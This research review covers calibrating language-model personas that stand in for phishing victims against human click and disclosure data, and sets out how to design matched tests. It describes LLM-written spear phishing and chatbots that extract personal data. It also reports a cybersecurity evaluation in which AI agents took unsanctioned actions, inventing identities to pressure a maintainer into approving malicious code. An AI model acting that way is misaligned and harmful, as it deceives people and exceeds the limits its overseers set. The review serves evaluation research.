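# Calibrating simulated phishing targets against human click and disclosure data

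## What does it mean to calibrate a simulated phishing target?

Phishing is online fraud in which an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender to get information, money or access from the recipient. The *phishing* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary collects definitions from official documents. In several of them, the attacker first draws someone to a fake website, and that person then reveals something there, such as a password. The FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, more than about any other type of internet crime, with losses of $215 million, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

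Language models can write phishing messages and carry on deceptive conversations, and researchers want to measure how well each model does this. The *attacker model* is the AI system they are testing. A *lure* is the message, or the opening of a conversation, meant to make a recipient click or disclose something. A lure's *click rate* is the share of recipients who follow its link, and its *disclosure rate* is the share who hand over the requested information. Some people click but disclose nothing, so the two rates can differ a good deal for the same lure.

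The simplest way to measure an attacker model is to send its lures to people and count the clicks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, with 101 people recruited in and around universities and randomly split into four groups. The click rate was 12% for generic spam, 54% for messages by human experts, 54% for messages Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote unaided, and 56% for messages it wrote with some human help.

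A *simulated target* is a second language model that takes the place of those recipients. Researchers instruct it to respond as a human recipient would, and the description of the person it plays is its *persona*. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make a simulated target. Researchers can give the model a few background characteristics, such as age, gender and education, or they can make it a "digital twin" of a real person by giving it an archive of that person's survey answers, interview transcripts and other records. Security researchers have tried both. *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy* (Asadi, Appiah and colleagues) draws 128 personas from the security and privacy literature, while *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its personas on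 real mailboxes from the energy company Enron. Only a persona copied from a real person can be compared with the behaviour of that particular person.

Phishing also threatens AI assistants that handle email, and *AgentPhishing* (2026) is a benchmark of attacks on them. The assistant is the real victim in these attacks, so the quantity to measure is its own failure rate, and it has no human behaviour to reproduce.

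Calibration, as defined by JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, has two steps. The first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known standards, including the uncertainty in both. The second uses that relation to turn later readings into results. For example, a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is usable once its owner knows the size of the error. For a simulated phishing target, the standard is how people behave and the reading is how personas behave. Researchers relate the two through a *matched comparison*, a study that presents the same lures to people and to simulated targets and records the same outcomes. Calibrated personas need not click as often as people do, but researchers must have measured how the two behaviours relate, and that relation must also hold for lures that no person has received.

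### Why evaluators want simulated targets

Comparing language models by testing their phishing emails on people takes many participants. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built could run models from several companies, but their 101 participants, split into four groups, were too few to compare those models, so the team chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet by judging the emails themselves. With about 25 people in a group, a click rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. By the usual sample-size formula, a study would need around 375 recipients per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between click rates of 54% and 64% at the 5% significance level.

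Workplace tests reach more people, but they are slow. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a test that sent employees more than 13,000 emails from January to December 2024. Each employee received at most one a month and ten in all, to keep the tests hard to predict. Several new attacker models can come out during a test that long. Personas can be tested without these limits. In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025) had a simulated victim rate every message from successive generations of phishing strategies, which would be too many for any panel of volunteers.

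People behave differently when they expect a phishing test, so realistic studies deceive their participants. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training inside a company, the ethics board waived informed consent and the researchers told staff nothing in advance. They acknowledged that the tests could interrupt work and embarrass those who fell for them, and they gave staff an explanation afterwards and 60 days to withdraw. Telling people beforehand avoids the deception but changes what the study measures. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants knew that they were reading simulated phishing messages and chose what they would do with each one. The researchers call the result click intention and warn against treating it as observed clicking.

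Some attacks are too harmful to try on people. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, a study of whether models will argue for dangerous ideas, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) call personalised experiments on people the most realistic kind of persuasion test, but say they are often too expensive or ethically infeasible when the topic is harmful. The same objection applies to a long conversation that exploits somebody's debts or loneliness to extract a password. Attacker models that can act online may also take actions outside the test. In August 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had identified 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. The institute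 knew of no real-world harm.

None of this helps unless personas resemble people in the relevant respect, and evaluators cannot assume that they do. Kowal and colleagues themselves write that simulations cannot fully reproduce human susceptibility to persuasion. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 15 studies of human participants into 30 tests and ran twelve models on them. The models averaged between 50 and 64, where 100 is perfect alignment with the human results, and newer or larger models did not reliably do better. The tests cover privacy choices and security attitudes, not phishing, and they score groups of personas rather than individuals, but people had proposed using simulated users for this sort of decision.

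### Three comparisons, and an example

A claim that simulated targets are realistic can mean at least three things. It can mean that personas click or disclose as often as people do (*absolute rate*), that lures rank in the same order of success with personas as with people (*rank preservation*), or that a persona gives the same response as the particular person it copies more often than chance would produce (*per-persona agreement*). No published phishing study appears to report all three, so showing how they differ requires invented numbers.

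Suppose that researchers send four lures to 100 people and to 100 personas, each persona built from one of those people.

| Lure | People who click | Personas that click | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| B | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| C | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| D | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

The personas' click rates rank the four lures in the same order as people's do, with A the weakest and D the strongest. But the personas click far too often, by 37 percentage points on average. The relative difference between lures A and D is also too small, since D is ten times as successful as A with people but only four times as successful with personas.

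Nearly correct rates would not guarantee the correct order either. Simulated rates of 5, 4, 12 and 18% would differ from the human rates by only two points on average but would still put A and B in the wrong order.

A similar pattern to the one in the table appears in real data from other fields. Hullman and colleagues discuss two large collections of psychology, management and social science experiments in which researchers compared simulated effects with human ones. The correlations were roughly 0.5 and 0.85, and the models overestimated the size of the effects in both collections.

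Per-persona agreement compares each person with their persona on a single lure. For lure C, 10 of the 100 people click and so do 50 of the 100 personas. If both the person and the persona click in 5 pairs, then the other 5 people who clicked have personas that did not, and the remaining 45 personas that did not click belong to people who did not click either. The pairs therefore agree in 5 + 45 = 50 cases out of 100.

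The personas matched the people in half of the pairs, which is the agreement expected by chance. If the personas' clicks were unrelated to the people's, both would click in 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of pairs and neither would click in 0.90 × 0.50 = 45%, for a total of 50%. These personas therefore provide no information about who clicks. The definition includes the comparison with chance because raw agreement can be high even when the personas fail to predict any clicks. A set of personas that refused every lure would agree with 90 of the 100 people on lure C but miss all ten who clicked.

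The rows of the same table trace a *rate map*, the function that turns a lure's human success rate into its simulated one: 2% becomes 20%, 5% becomes 35%, and so on. Calibration uses this map in reverse. Suppose 42% of personas click on a fifth lure that has not been tested on people. The map gives an estimated human click rate between 5% and 10%, or about 7% by linear interpolation. Lures A to D are *anchor lures*, which are tested on both people and personas so that researchers can correct the simulated results for other lures. The correction assumes that the fifth lure follows the same map, but a very different type of lure might not. It also does not improve per-persona agreement, because the map contains only group rates.

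Hullman and colleagues use the term "statistical calibration" only for formal methods of this kind, which combine a human sample with a usually larger simulated one and adjust for the discrepancy between them. They contrast these methods with a common shortcut, in which researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. The formal methods can give unbiased estimates if their stated assumptions hold, but the shortcut doesn't guarantee this even when the initial match is good.

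### Which decision needs which comparison

A company that can afford only one training exercise may want to use the type of lure most likely to catch its staff. A correct ranking of the lures is enough to make that choice. In the example, lure D ranks first for both the personas and the people, so the 37-point error doesn't change which lure the company picks.

An evaluator comparing attacker models wants to know which is more dangerous, not how many people each would fool. But the evaluator usually compares averages over many lures from each model, and a simulated target can rank individual lures correctly and still get the order of the averages wrong.

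Anyone estimating real harm needs absolute rates. An organisation with 1,000 staff that trusted the simulated click rate for lure B would prepare for 350 clicks and get about 50. If it is worried about stolen passwords, it also needs the disclosure rate, which requires a simulator that models what happens after the click. In *From Trust to Compromise*, Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues (2026) built one that counts a victim as compromised only after a further action, such as submitting credentials on a malicious site.

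Even a correct rate is not an estimate of harm. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that risk also depends on how often attackers would use a capability and how much damage each use would do. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately make their messages easy to see through so that only the most susceptible people respond. An attacker who does this is not trying to get the highest possible click rate.

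Identifying vulnerable people depends on per-persona agreement. Suppose that a security team gave extra training to the 50 people whose personas clicked on lure C, and that this reached five of the ten people who actually clicked. Choosing 50 people at random would, on average, reach just as many. Comparing groups requires less agreement. To learn whether older employees click more than younger ones, the team needs accurate click rates for each age group, but the personas don't have to match individual employees. A simulation with a single persona can't be used for either purpose. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) used one generic "ordinary user" as its victim to keep the experiment controlled, and lists this as a limitation because real susceptibility to scams varies with age, financial literacy and familiarity with technology.

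## What do human click and disclosure rates measure?

Published click rates for phishing range from under 4% to over 50%, so anyone calibrating personas has to choose which human rate to match. A persona that clicks on half of its emails would look far too gullible compared with the people in one study and about right compared with those in another. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted, where people saw the lure, and who they were.

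### From delivery to disclosure

Before a phishing email does harm, the mail server has to accept it, and the recipient has to open it, click the link and enter information on the linked page. Most emails fail at one of these stages. Reporting the email to a security team is a separate response, since people can do it at any point, even after they have entered a password.

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) recorded how many of 9,129 employees at a large public university opened a simulated phishing email, clicked its link and entered data. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organisation, usually from an account that an attacker has taken over, so the team used internal addresses. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote one email on each of three topics, and each employee received one of the six. The rates below combine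 the two versions on each topic and are shares of all recipients.

| Topic of the lure | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 3,031 | 61.8% | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| Announcement about a current event | 3,070 | 38.1% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| Job offer from an unfamiliar colleague | 3,028 | 51.1% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| All topics | 9,129 | 50.3% | 11.5% | 5.1% |

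The 1,052 people who clicked were 11.5% of those who received an email and 22.9% of those who opened one. The 463 people who entered data were 5.1% of recipients, 10.1% of openers and 44.0% of clickers. Any of these five percentages could be reported as the "success rate".

The ranking of the lures can also depend on which outcome is measured. More people opened the job offer than the event announcement, but the announcement got nearly twice as many clicks. The share of clickers who disclose data also varies by lure. Half of those who clicked on the supervisor's request entered data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer. An evaluator who has calibrated a simulator on clicks therefore can't get a disclosure rate by multiplying its click rate by a constant.

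The same problem affects comparisons between authors, which are closer to what evaluators of attacker models want. For the event announcement, GPT-4's version had a click rate of 10.3% and the professional's had 6.7%. But more people also opened GPT-4's version (40.4% against 36.1%), so part of its lead arose before anyone read the full message. Among people who opened the email, the click rate was 25.6% for GPT-4's version and 18.5% for the professional's.

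The click rate also depends on whether it counts emails or people. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a large company, which sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. The employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails (6,680 of 117,864), but 32.1% of the employees clicked at least once. A persona that sees a single email should be compared with the 5.7% rate.

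The company also counted dangerous actions, meaning that someone submitted a password or enabled macros (small programs inside a document). There were 4,885 of these, equal to 4.1% of the emails and 73% of the clicks. The 73% is too high to use as a general conversion rate because three of the eight lures carried attachments, and the company couldn't detect when someone only opened one. For those lures, the researchers set the number of clicks equal to the number of dangerous actions. The company also didn't check whether passwords were real, so the 4,885 may include nonsense entries.

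Employees reported 11,035 of the simulated emails, or about 9.4%. At least about 85% of the emails led to neither a recorded click nor a report. Doing nothing is by far the most common response to a phishing email at work, so a realistic simulated target needs that option.

### Field tests at work

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested personalised lures on the staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Their system searched the web for each person's email address, then used small language models to build a profile from the results and write an email. The writing model was a fine-tuned Phi-4 14B. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Other staff received either a generic password-reset notice based on a human-written template or a generic survey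 invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Type of lure | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Generic, model-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Personalised, model-written | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human-written | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |

The researchers give the four rates as 4.1, 3.7, 10.0 and 24.2%. They intended all of them as shares of delivered emails, but the 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of delivered emails it would be 10.4%, so the error hardly matters. Whether one divides by emails sent or delivered matters more for the model-written generic lure, because a fifth of those emails never arrived.

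The two groups of recipients also differed, because personalisation requires information online about the recipient and most of the generic emails went to staff without any. As a check, Czybik and colleagues sent generic lures to 600 people who did have public information, and 32 of the 547 delivered emails (5.9%) got a click. The model-written personalised lures were about 1.8 times as successful as these, whereas the researchers say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate across the whole sample. The 1.8 is a rough estimate because 32 clicks is a small number, but it compares similar recipients.

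Click rates also vary by job role. In the study by Bethany and colleagues, 14.1% of employees in student roles clicked, compared with 11.6% of faculty and researchers. Employees who supervised others clicked on the event announcement more often than the workforce as a whole (13.7% against 8.4%), but slightly less often on the supposed request from their own supervisor (19.0% against 21.5%). Personas therefore need the same mix of jobs as the people they are compared with, and a single adjustment for gullibility would not reproduce this pattern.

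Participants in all of these field tests had some reason to expect simulated phishing. TU Braunschweig required Czybik and colleagues to brief everyone a week before the first lures went out. The researchers provided training material and told staff not to click on suspicious links, even if they thought the links were part of an exercise, but didn't give the exact dates. Because of this warning, they consider their click rates a lower bound, and they cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them. Employees in the study by Lain and colleagues knew only that their company sometimes ran exercises.

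Warnings in the email program can greatly reduce clicks. On the advice of Lain and colleagues, the company randomly assigned participants to three groups of almost equal size, which saw no warning, a short warning or a detailed warning above the simulated emails. The group without warnings made 3,964 of the 6,680 clicks, which works out at a click rate of about 10% without a warning and 3.5% with one. The overall rate of 5.7% combines these groups, so a simulated target that sees emails without warnings should be compared with the 10% rate.

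### Volunteers and stated intentions

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet study described earlier, in which more than half of the people who got a personalised email clicked, took place in yet another setting. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of that paper, describes how the researchers recruited participants. They put up flyers and wrote to university email groups, offering a $5 gift card or donation. People who signed up gave their affiliation and field of work, and the researchers told them to expect marketing emails targeted with this information. The researchers did not mention phishing or say that they would track clicks.

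These volunteers were expecting relevant emails from strangers, which probably made them readier to click than staff who had just read a warning about phishing. The personalised emails at TU Braunschweig also went to university staff and mostly had academic themes, yet the model-written ones got a click rate of only 10.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much stronger than the models Czybik and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference but not all of it, because the rates for human-written emails were also far apart, at 54% for Heiding and colleagues and 24% at TU Braunschweig. One might have expected the opposite result, since the human-written emails at TU Braunschweig were individual, while Heiding and colleagues sent everyone in their human-expert group the same research invitation.

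Some studies ask people what they would do with an email instead of recording what they do. In *Engineered Persuasion*, 180 US workers read emails that GPT-4o had written using details about their jobs, and chose to open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses. They had to pick one of four actions for each email: open the link, investigate, delete or report. They couldn't choose to ignore the email, although that is what employees usually do. They also read every message, whereas half of the recipients in the lateral phishing study never opened theirs. The 36.9% is therefore more comparable to that study's rate among people who opened the email (22.9%) than to its rate among all recipients (11.5%). Even this comparison is loose, because people who open an email at work have already seen something in the sender or subject line that interested them.

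Stated intentions may also respond differently from actual clicks to changes in the lure. In the survey, the share of responses that chose the link rose from 31.9% when the model had only the person's workplace to 43.0% when it also had their job, a coworker and a shared project. At TU Braunschweig, the click rate was 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for those with medium ones and 6.3% for those with long ones. These results do not directly contradict each other, because each survey participant saw all four levels of detail, while the three university groups contained different people, and those with a large online presence may be more careful. Czybik and colleagues also found that their models used fewer concrete details when given a longer profile. Still, a simulator that reproduced the survey result perfectly might predict the field result badly.

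Some researchers measure suspicion instead of clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated how suspicious emails seemed, because the team had ethical concerns about measuring how well the lures worked on the people they targeted. Such ratings can be used to rank lures, but not to calculate how often they succeed.

### Disclosure in conversation

A chatbot can ask for information without sending a link, so researchers have to decide what counts as complying. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B) with four sets of instructions. Three of the sets told the model to collect personal information. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of talking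 to a chatbot. More than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24% on a voluntary form.

The 90% disclosure rate is not comparable with the 5.1% of university employees who entered data on a phishing page. Zhan and colleagues counted any item from 103 categories as a disclosure, most commonly age, hobbies and country, and the participants were paid to have a conversation. Someone who tells a chatbot about a hobby would not necessarily hand over a password.

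Some of the disclosures were false. The researchers compared what a sample of participants had told the chatbot with their records on Prolific, the site used to recruit them. The researchers could check the details of 41 people who admitted giving fake data, and 40 of them had given fake data. Of 20 people who said their data were real, 17 had given details that matched their records.

People lied more to some chatbots than to others. Of the 40 people with confirmed fake data, 33 had talked to a chatbot that openly asked for information or gave useful help before asking. Only four had talked to one that offered emotional support. The open and helpful chatbots had collected the most items, so counting only true disclosures would narrow their lead over the supportive chatbot and might reverse it.

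*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) measured compliance with a request in a study of romance-baiting, in which scammers build an emotional relationship over weeks of text messages and then steer the victim into a fake investment. In a seven-day simulation of the trust-building stage, each participant chatted with a human and with an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation, without knowing that one of them was an AI. On the last day, both tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human with 18%.

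With 22 participants, those percentages correspond to ten people and four. Everyone had both partners, so the comparison needs a paired test, and a gap of six people reaches the usual 5% threshold only if nobody installed the app for the human partner alone. The partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew before the end, and counting them as refusals would lower the rates to 31% and 12.5%. That may be too strict, because the researchers say the withdrawals had nothing to do with the study. But how withdrawals are counted matters for calibration, because a simulated target will keep talking for all seven days unless the evaluator gives it a way to leave.

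### Laboratory judgements and field behaviour

The Phishing Email Suspicion Test is a laboratory task in which people rate a mixture of phishing and legitimate emails on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". The test's developers compared the ratings with the results of a field exercise and found that lures that worked better in the field aroused less suspicion in the laboratory. This is a reason to trust such ratings for ranking lures, but it does not establish how often a person who rates an email as fairly safe would click on it.

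The test can measure something that field exercises usually can't, which is whether people distinguish phishing from ordinary email. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, researchers used a short version with 40 emails and scored it with a statistic called *d′* ("d-prime"). If *H* is the share of phishing emails that a person marks as suspicious, and *F* is the share of safe emails that they mark as suspicious, then

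*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Someone who flags 80% of phishing emails and 20% of safe ones scores about 1.7. Someone who flags 80% of both scores zero. Both of them might click on equally few lures, so a field test that sends only lures could not tell them apart. Nor could it expose a persona that refuses every email, safe or not.

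*The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* lists, as limitations, several ways its laboratory experiment differed from using a real inbox. Half of the emails were phishing, a much higher share than most people receive, and participants knew the aim of the research and had as long as they liked to decide. The researchers expect the announced aim and the laboratory setting to raise suspicion, and the extra time to improve decisions.

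The 36.9% click intention in *Engineered Persuasion* is higher than the click rate for any lure in the three workplace studies, although people who know about a test would be expected to click less than people at work. This is probably because survey participants read messages that they might have left unopened at work, and because choosing a link in a questionnaire carries no risk. The relative strength of these opposing effects will vary between studies, so no single correction converts a laboratory rate into a field rate.

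### Which human figure suits which simulated outcome

The right human figure depends on what the persona is able to do in the simulation.

| What the simulated target does | Closest human figure | Studies with such data |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the full text of a lure, then clicks or does not | Clicks per opened email | Bethany and colleagues |
| Sees an inbox and may leave the lure unopened | Clicks per delivered email | Czybik and colleagues; Lain and colleagues |
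| Says which action it would take | Stated intention | *Engineered Persuasion* |
| Fills in a form on a fake website | Data entry per recipient | Bethany and colleagues |
| Answers questions in a conversation | Disclosure of the same type of information | Zhan and colleagues |
| Agrees to a request after a long conversation | Compliance with the same request | Gressel and colleagues |

Clicks per opened email is only an approximate standard for a persona that always receives the full text, because people choose which emails to open. An evaluator can reduce the mismatch by first showing the persona only the sender and subject line and letting it decide whether to open the email. This also produces a simulated open rate to compare with the human one.

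Many simulated clicks are stated intentions. A language model that answers "I would click on the link" has done what the survey participants did, so its answers should be compared with theirs. An evaluator interested in real attacks will still prefer field clicks as the standard. The rate map then has to account for the differences between intention and behaviour and between model and person, both of which may vary with the type of lure.

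The evaluator should decide in advance which piece of information counts as a disclosure, and count it only if it is true. Checking this is easier with personas than with people, because the evaluator can compare the password or date of birth a persona gives with the one in its description.

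## How is a matched test of people and personas designed, and has one been run?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study comparing how often people and simulated targets click or disclose information when sent the same phishing lures. Searches of preprints and the wider web found none. But researchers have carried out most of the parts separately. They have run phishing tests on staff, built personas from several kinds of data, and simulated conversations in which one language model tries to deceive another. A matched test can borrow from all of this work.

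### Recruiting people and choosing the emails

The research team must recruit participants and collect the information for their personas, such as questionnaire answers about their work, background and email habits, before anyone receives a lure. Someone who has just fallen for a phishing email may describe themselves as less careful than they would have a week earlier, and a persona built from that answer would already contain part of the outcome it is supposed to predict. For the same reason, whoever writes the personas should not know who clicked.

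Participants and personas then receive the same mixture of lures and harmless emails. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents leak login details, offers a good way to choose the harmless emails. It pairs each phishing scenario with a legitimate one that has the same brand and instructions and differs only in using a genuine website. A matched test could likewise pair each lure with a real request for the same thing. Suppose people follow the link in 10% of lures and 60% of genuine requests, while personas follow it in 10% of both. The click rates on the lures would match, even though the personas, unlike the people, avoid genuine links as often as malicious ones.

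Including harmless emails can also change how we interpret the human results. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, participants who saw real spear-phishing emails, from a collection by the industry group APWG, rated them on average 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless emails. Participants who saw model-written lures instead rated them 0.36 points less suspicious than the harmless emails. A study with only lures could have shown that the model-written ones aroused less suspicion than the real ones, but not that they aroused less suspicion than harmless emails.

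The lures should arrive in a random order and some days apart, because people learn from them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses a phishing programme at a large research university in which clicking opened a training page. In a matched test, such a page would change responses to later lures, but only among people who had clicked. The links should therefore lead to an uninformative page, such as an error page, until the last lure has gone out. Each persona should also see the emails in the same order as its human counterpart, along with a record of its own earlier actions. If that is too complicated, the team can compare responses to the first lure only.

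Finally, the team needs a deadline, such as a week after delivery, and the same list of possible actions for people and personas: open the email, follow the link, submit information, reply, report, delete, or do nothing. Heiding and colleagues suspected that some of their participants did not check their email regularly, in which case their click rates would underestimate how many people the lures could deceive. A persona always checks its email unless the simulation makes it miss some, so the team should record which participants used their mailbox before the deadline.

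### Building the personas

Li and colleagues compared four ways of describing a simulated person in their benchmark of security and privacy behaviour. All four start from the same demographic facts, and three add text written by a language model. A matched test can also base the descriptions on participants' own records.

| Method | What the simulated target receives | Main problem for a phishing test |
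|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Sex, age, education and income | People with similar backgrounds get nearly identical personas |
| Invented biography | The same facts plus a name, personality, hobbies and life experiences | The added details have no basis in the participant's life |
| Security attitudes | The same facts plus how the person usually regards security and privacy | People's attitudes may differ from what they do |
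| Scenario-specific traits | The same facts plus habits that bear on the decision being tested | The description can give away the answer |
| Participant records | Survey answers, interviews, emails or earlier test results | The records are private and may contain the outcome |

One of the invented people in the benchmark is Marcus, a 34-year-old warehouse supervisor who coaches his daughter's football team. The security-attitude version of his description adds that he values his privacy but rarely thinks about online security. The scenario-specific version adds that he accepts an app's permissions quickly when the app seems useful. In a matched test, the team could instead base the same kinds of description on participants' answers. For example, participants could complete the Security Behavior Intentions Scale, a published 16-item questionnaire, and each participant's persona could include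 their responses.

Scenario-specific traits need the most care. Describing a persona as someone who follows links when in a hurry is almost an instruction to click. This is acceptable if the participant reported the habit before the test, because the test then measures whether the model can turn a reported habit into the right action, but it is circular if a researcher chose the trait to get the desired results. The benefit of adding such traits may be small. In Li and colleagues' behaviour tests, which did not include phishing, personas with these traits averaged 58.6 out of 100, compared with 56.7 for personas with demographics alone.

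Real records are the richest source of detail for personas. Miao and colleagues had GPT-5 write a professional profile of each Enron employee from that person's past activity, and gave the simulated employees up to 32 days of real email history. Extending the history from one day to 32 made at least one aspect of the simulation less realistic, raising the error in how often pairs of employees wrote to each other in both directions from 0.28 to 0.44. A randomly rewired network had an error of 0.17. The agents also sent too many messages, and the researchers suspect that training models to be helpful makes them too responsive.

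Records of earlier phishing tests are closer to the behaviour in question. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* uses logs of 192,840 emails sent to 19,341 employees in 17 campaigns from June 2016 to February 2020, or about ten emails per person. A team with such logs could build each persona from the earlier campaigns and keep the later ones for the test. It would then have to check that the language model predicts clicks better than the click history alone. Someone who clicked on four of nine earlier lures is probably more likely than average to click on the tenth, and a simple formula can make that prediction without a persona.

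Since personas cost little to run, the team can try several methods on the same participants. One should describe the target only as an ordinary employee. If it matches the human results as well as the detailed personas do, the added details are not improving the match.

### What counts as the same lure

A fixed lure, such as a notice to all staff, is the easiest to match because every person and persona can receive the same words, but they may still not receive the same information. A person has to hover over a button to see where it leads, whereas a model that reads the email's source text gets the full web address immediately. The team should give personas either an image of the email as displayed or a text version that hides the address until the persona chooses to inspect it.

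A personalised lure contains facts about its recipient, so it should go only to that person and to the persona built from them. Sending it to another persona would test how that persona reacts to an email about a stranger's job. The team should generate each lure once and send the saved text to both, since a model will usually write a different email if prompted again. Personalised emails are cheap to generate, and Czybik and colleagues spent only about $0.03 on each.

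Personalised lures pose a harder problem because the persona's response depends on which facts it contains. An attacker's profile of someone, assembled from web searches, can be out of date or mix up two people with the same name. The real recipient would notice if an email mentioned a project they never worked on. A persona built from the attacker's profile would contain the same mistake, so it may click when the person would not. If the persona's description is too thin, it may treat a correct detail as suspicious when the person would recognise it. Personas should therefore contain what participants said about themselves, including facts that an attacker might get wrong.

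The study estimates how often a method succeeds, such as having one attacker model write emails from a certain kind of profile, which is often what an evaluator wants to know. It can't produce a click rate for any single personalised lure, because each participant gets a different text.

In a conversation, the attacker model's second message depends on the reply to its first, so a person and their persona will soon receive different messages. The team can keep only the starting conditions the same: the version of the attacker model, its instructions and settings, what it knows about the target, the opening message, and the limit on length. Timing will still differ, because a simulated target normally answers at once, while volunteers in the study by Gressel and colleagues chatted with an AI agent over WhatsApp for a week and could reply when it suited them. A difference in disclosure could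 then come from the target's behaviour or from the attacker taking a different approach in response to it, and the team can't tell which from the final outcome alone.

Replaying real transcripts can help separate these explanations. The team shows the persona a real conversation up to a certain point, has it write the next reply, and compares that reply with what the person wrote. Both are responding to the same messages. But the persona has also read the person's earlier replies, which reveal a lot about how that person responds, so the comparison probably overstates how well the persona would do in a conversation of its own.

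### Asking a question and presenting an inbox

Many simulations show the target a single message and ask for a judgement about it. In Sato and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 played the victim. It assessed each message separately, writing out its reasoning before rating how likely it was to click on a scale from 1 to 10. This is a reasonable way to choose between attack strategies, which is what they used it for, but it differs from receiving mail. Most people don't write a paragraph about a message before deciding whether to click, and they read it among other messages while trying to get something else done.

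Asking "is this phishing?" moves the test further from ordinary behaviour, because it tells the recipient what to look for. A model may answer that question very well, but a person with the same ability will still click if they never think to ask it. A persona's accuracy at detecting phishing is therefore weak evidence of how a busy person would behave.

People's answers also depend on the question. Personal details made participants in *Engineered Persuasion* noticeably more willing to choose the link, but each additional level of detail raised their rating of how convincing the email was by only 2.4 points out of 100. A reader who saw only the ratings might conclude that the extra detail hardly mattered.

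A better simulation gives the persona a mailbox and a job to do, such as dealing with the morning's messages, and doesn't mention security. Miao and colleagues came close to this. Their simulated recipients handled about eight phishing emails for every hundred legitimate ones, and could reply, ignore a message, click a link, open an attachment or flag an email as phishing. But the researchers also told them to be mindful of phishing. The university staff in Czybik and colleagues' study were also warned, but a week or more before the lures arrived, so they could have forgotten the warning. A model has the warning in its instructions every time it makes a decision.

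The team can measure the effect of asking directly by running the same personas on the same lures twice, once with a direct question and once with an inbox. If 5% of personas fall for a lure when asked about it and 25% do so in the inbox, the test format matters more than most differences between lures. The comparison is also worth running with a separate group of people, since the effect may be larger for models than for humans.

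### Repeated responses, model versions and the analysis plan

A language model can give different answers to the same input. How much they vary depends partly on its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Miao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, which makes results easier to reproduce. Li and colleagues used 0.3 and collected one response from each persona. Low temperatures can distort a click rate. Suppose a model gives every persona a 30% chance of clicking on a lure and answers without reasoning first. At a temperature of 1, about 30% of the personas will click, but at zero none will, because the model always picks the more likely answer.

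Repeating each simulated response, say 20 times, gives an estimate of how likely each persona is to click. The repeats are not extra participants, though. With 280 personas, 20 repeats produce 5,600 responses to each lure, but responses from the same persona resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 5,600 responses are worth only about

5,600 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 530

independent ones. An analysis that treats them as 5,600 separate recipients will make the simulated rate look far more precise than it is.

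The team also has to fix the exact version of the model that plays the targets. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, eight models each played the same ordinary user. In English, the scam succeeded in 0.8% of conversations when DeepSeek-R1 played the victim and in 16.5% when Qwen-Max did. A model's name is not specific enough, because companies update models without changing their names. Miao and colleagues gave the dated version, GPT-4o-mini-2024-07-18, which others can use to repeat their work for as long as it remains available.

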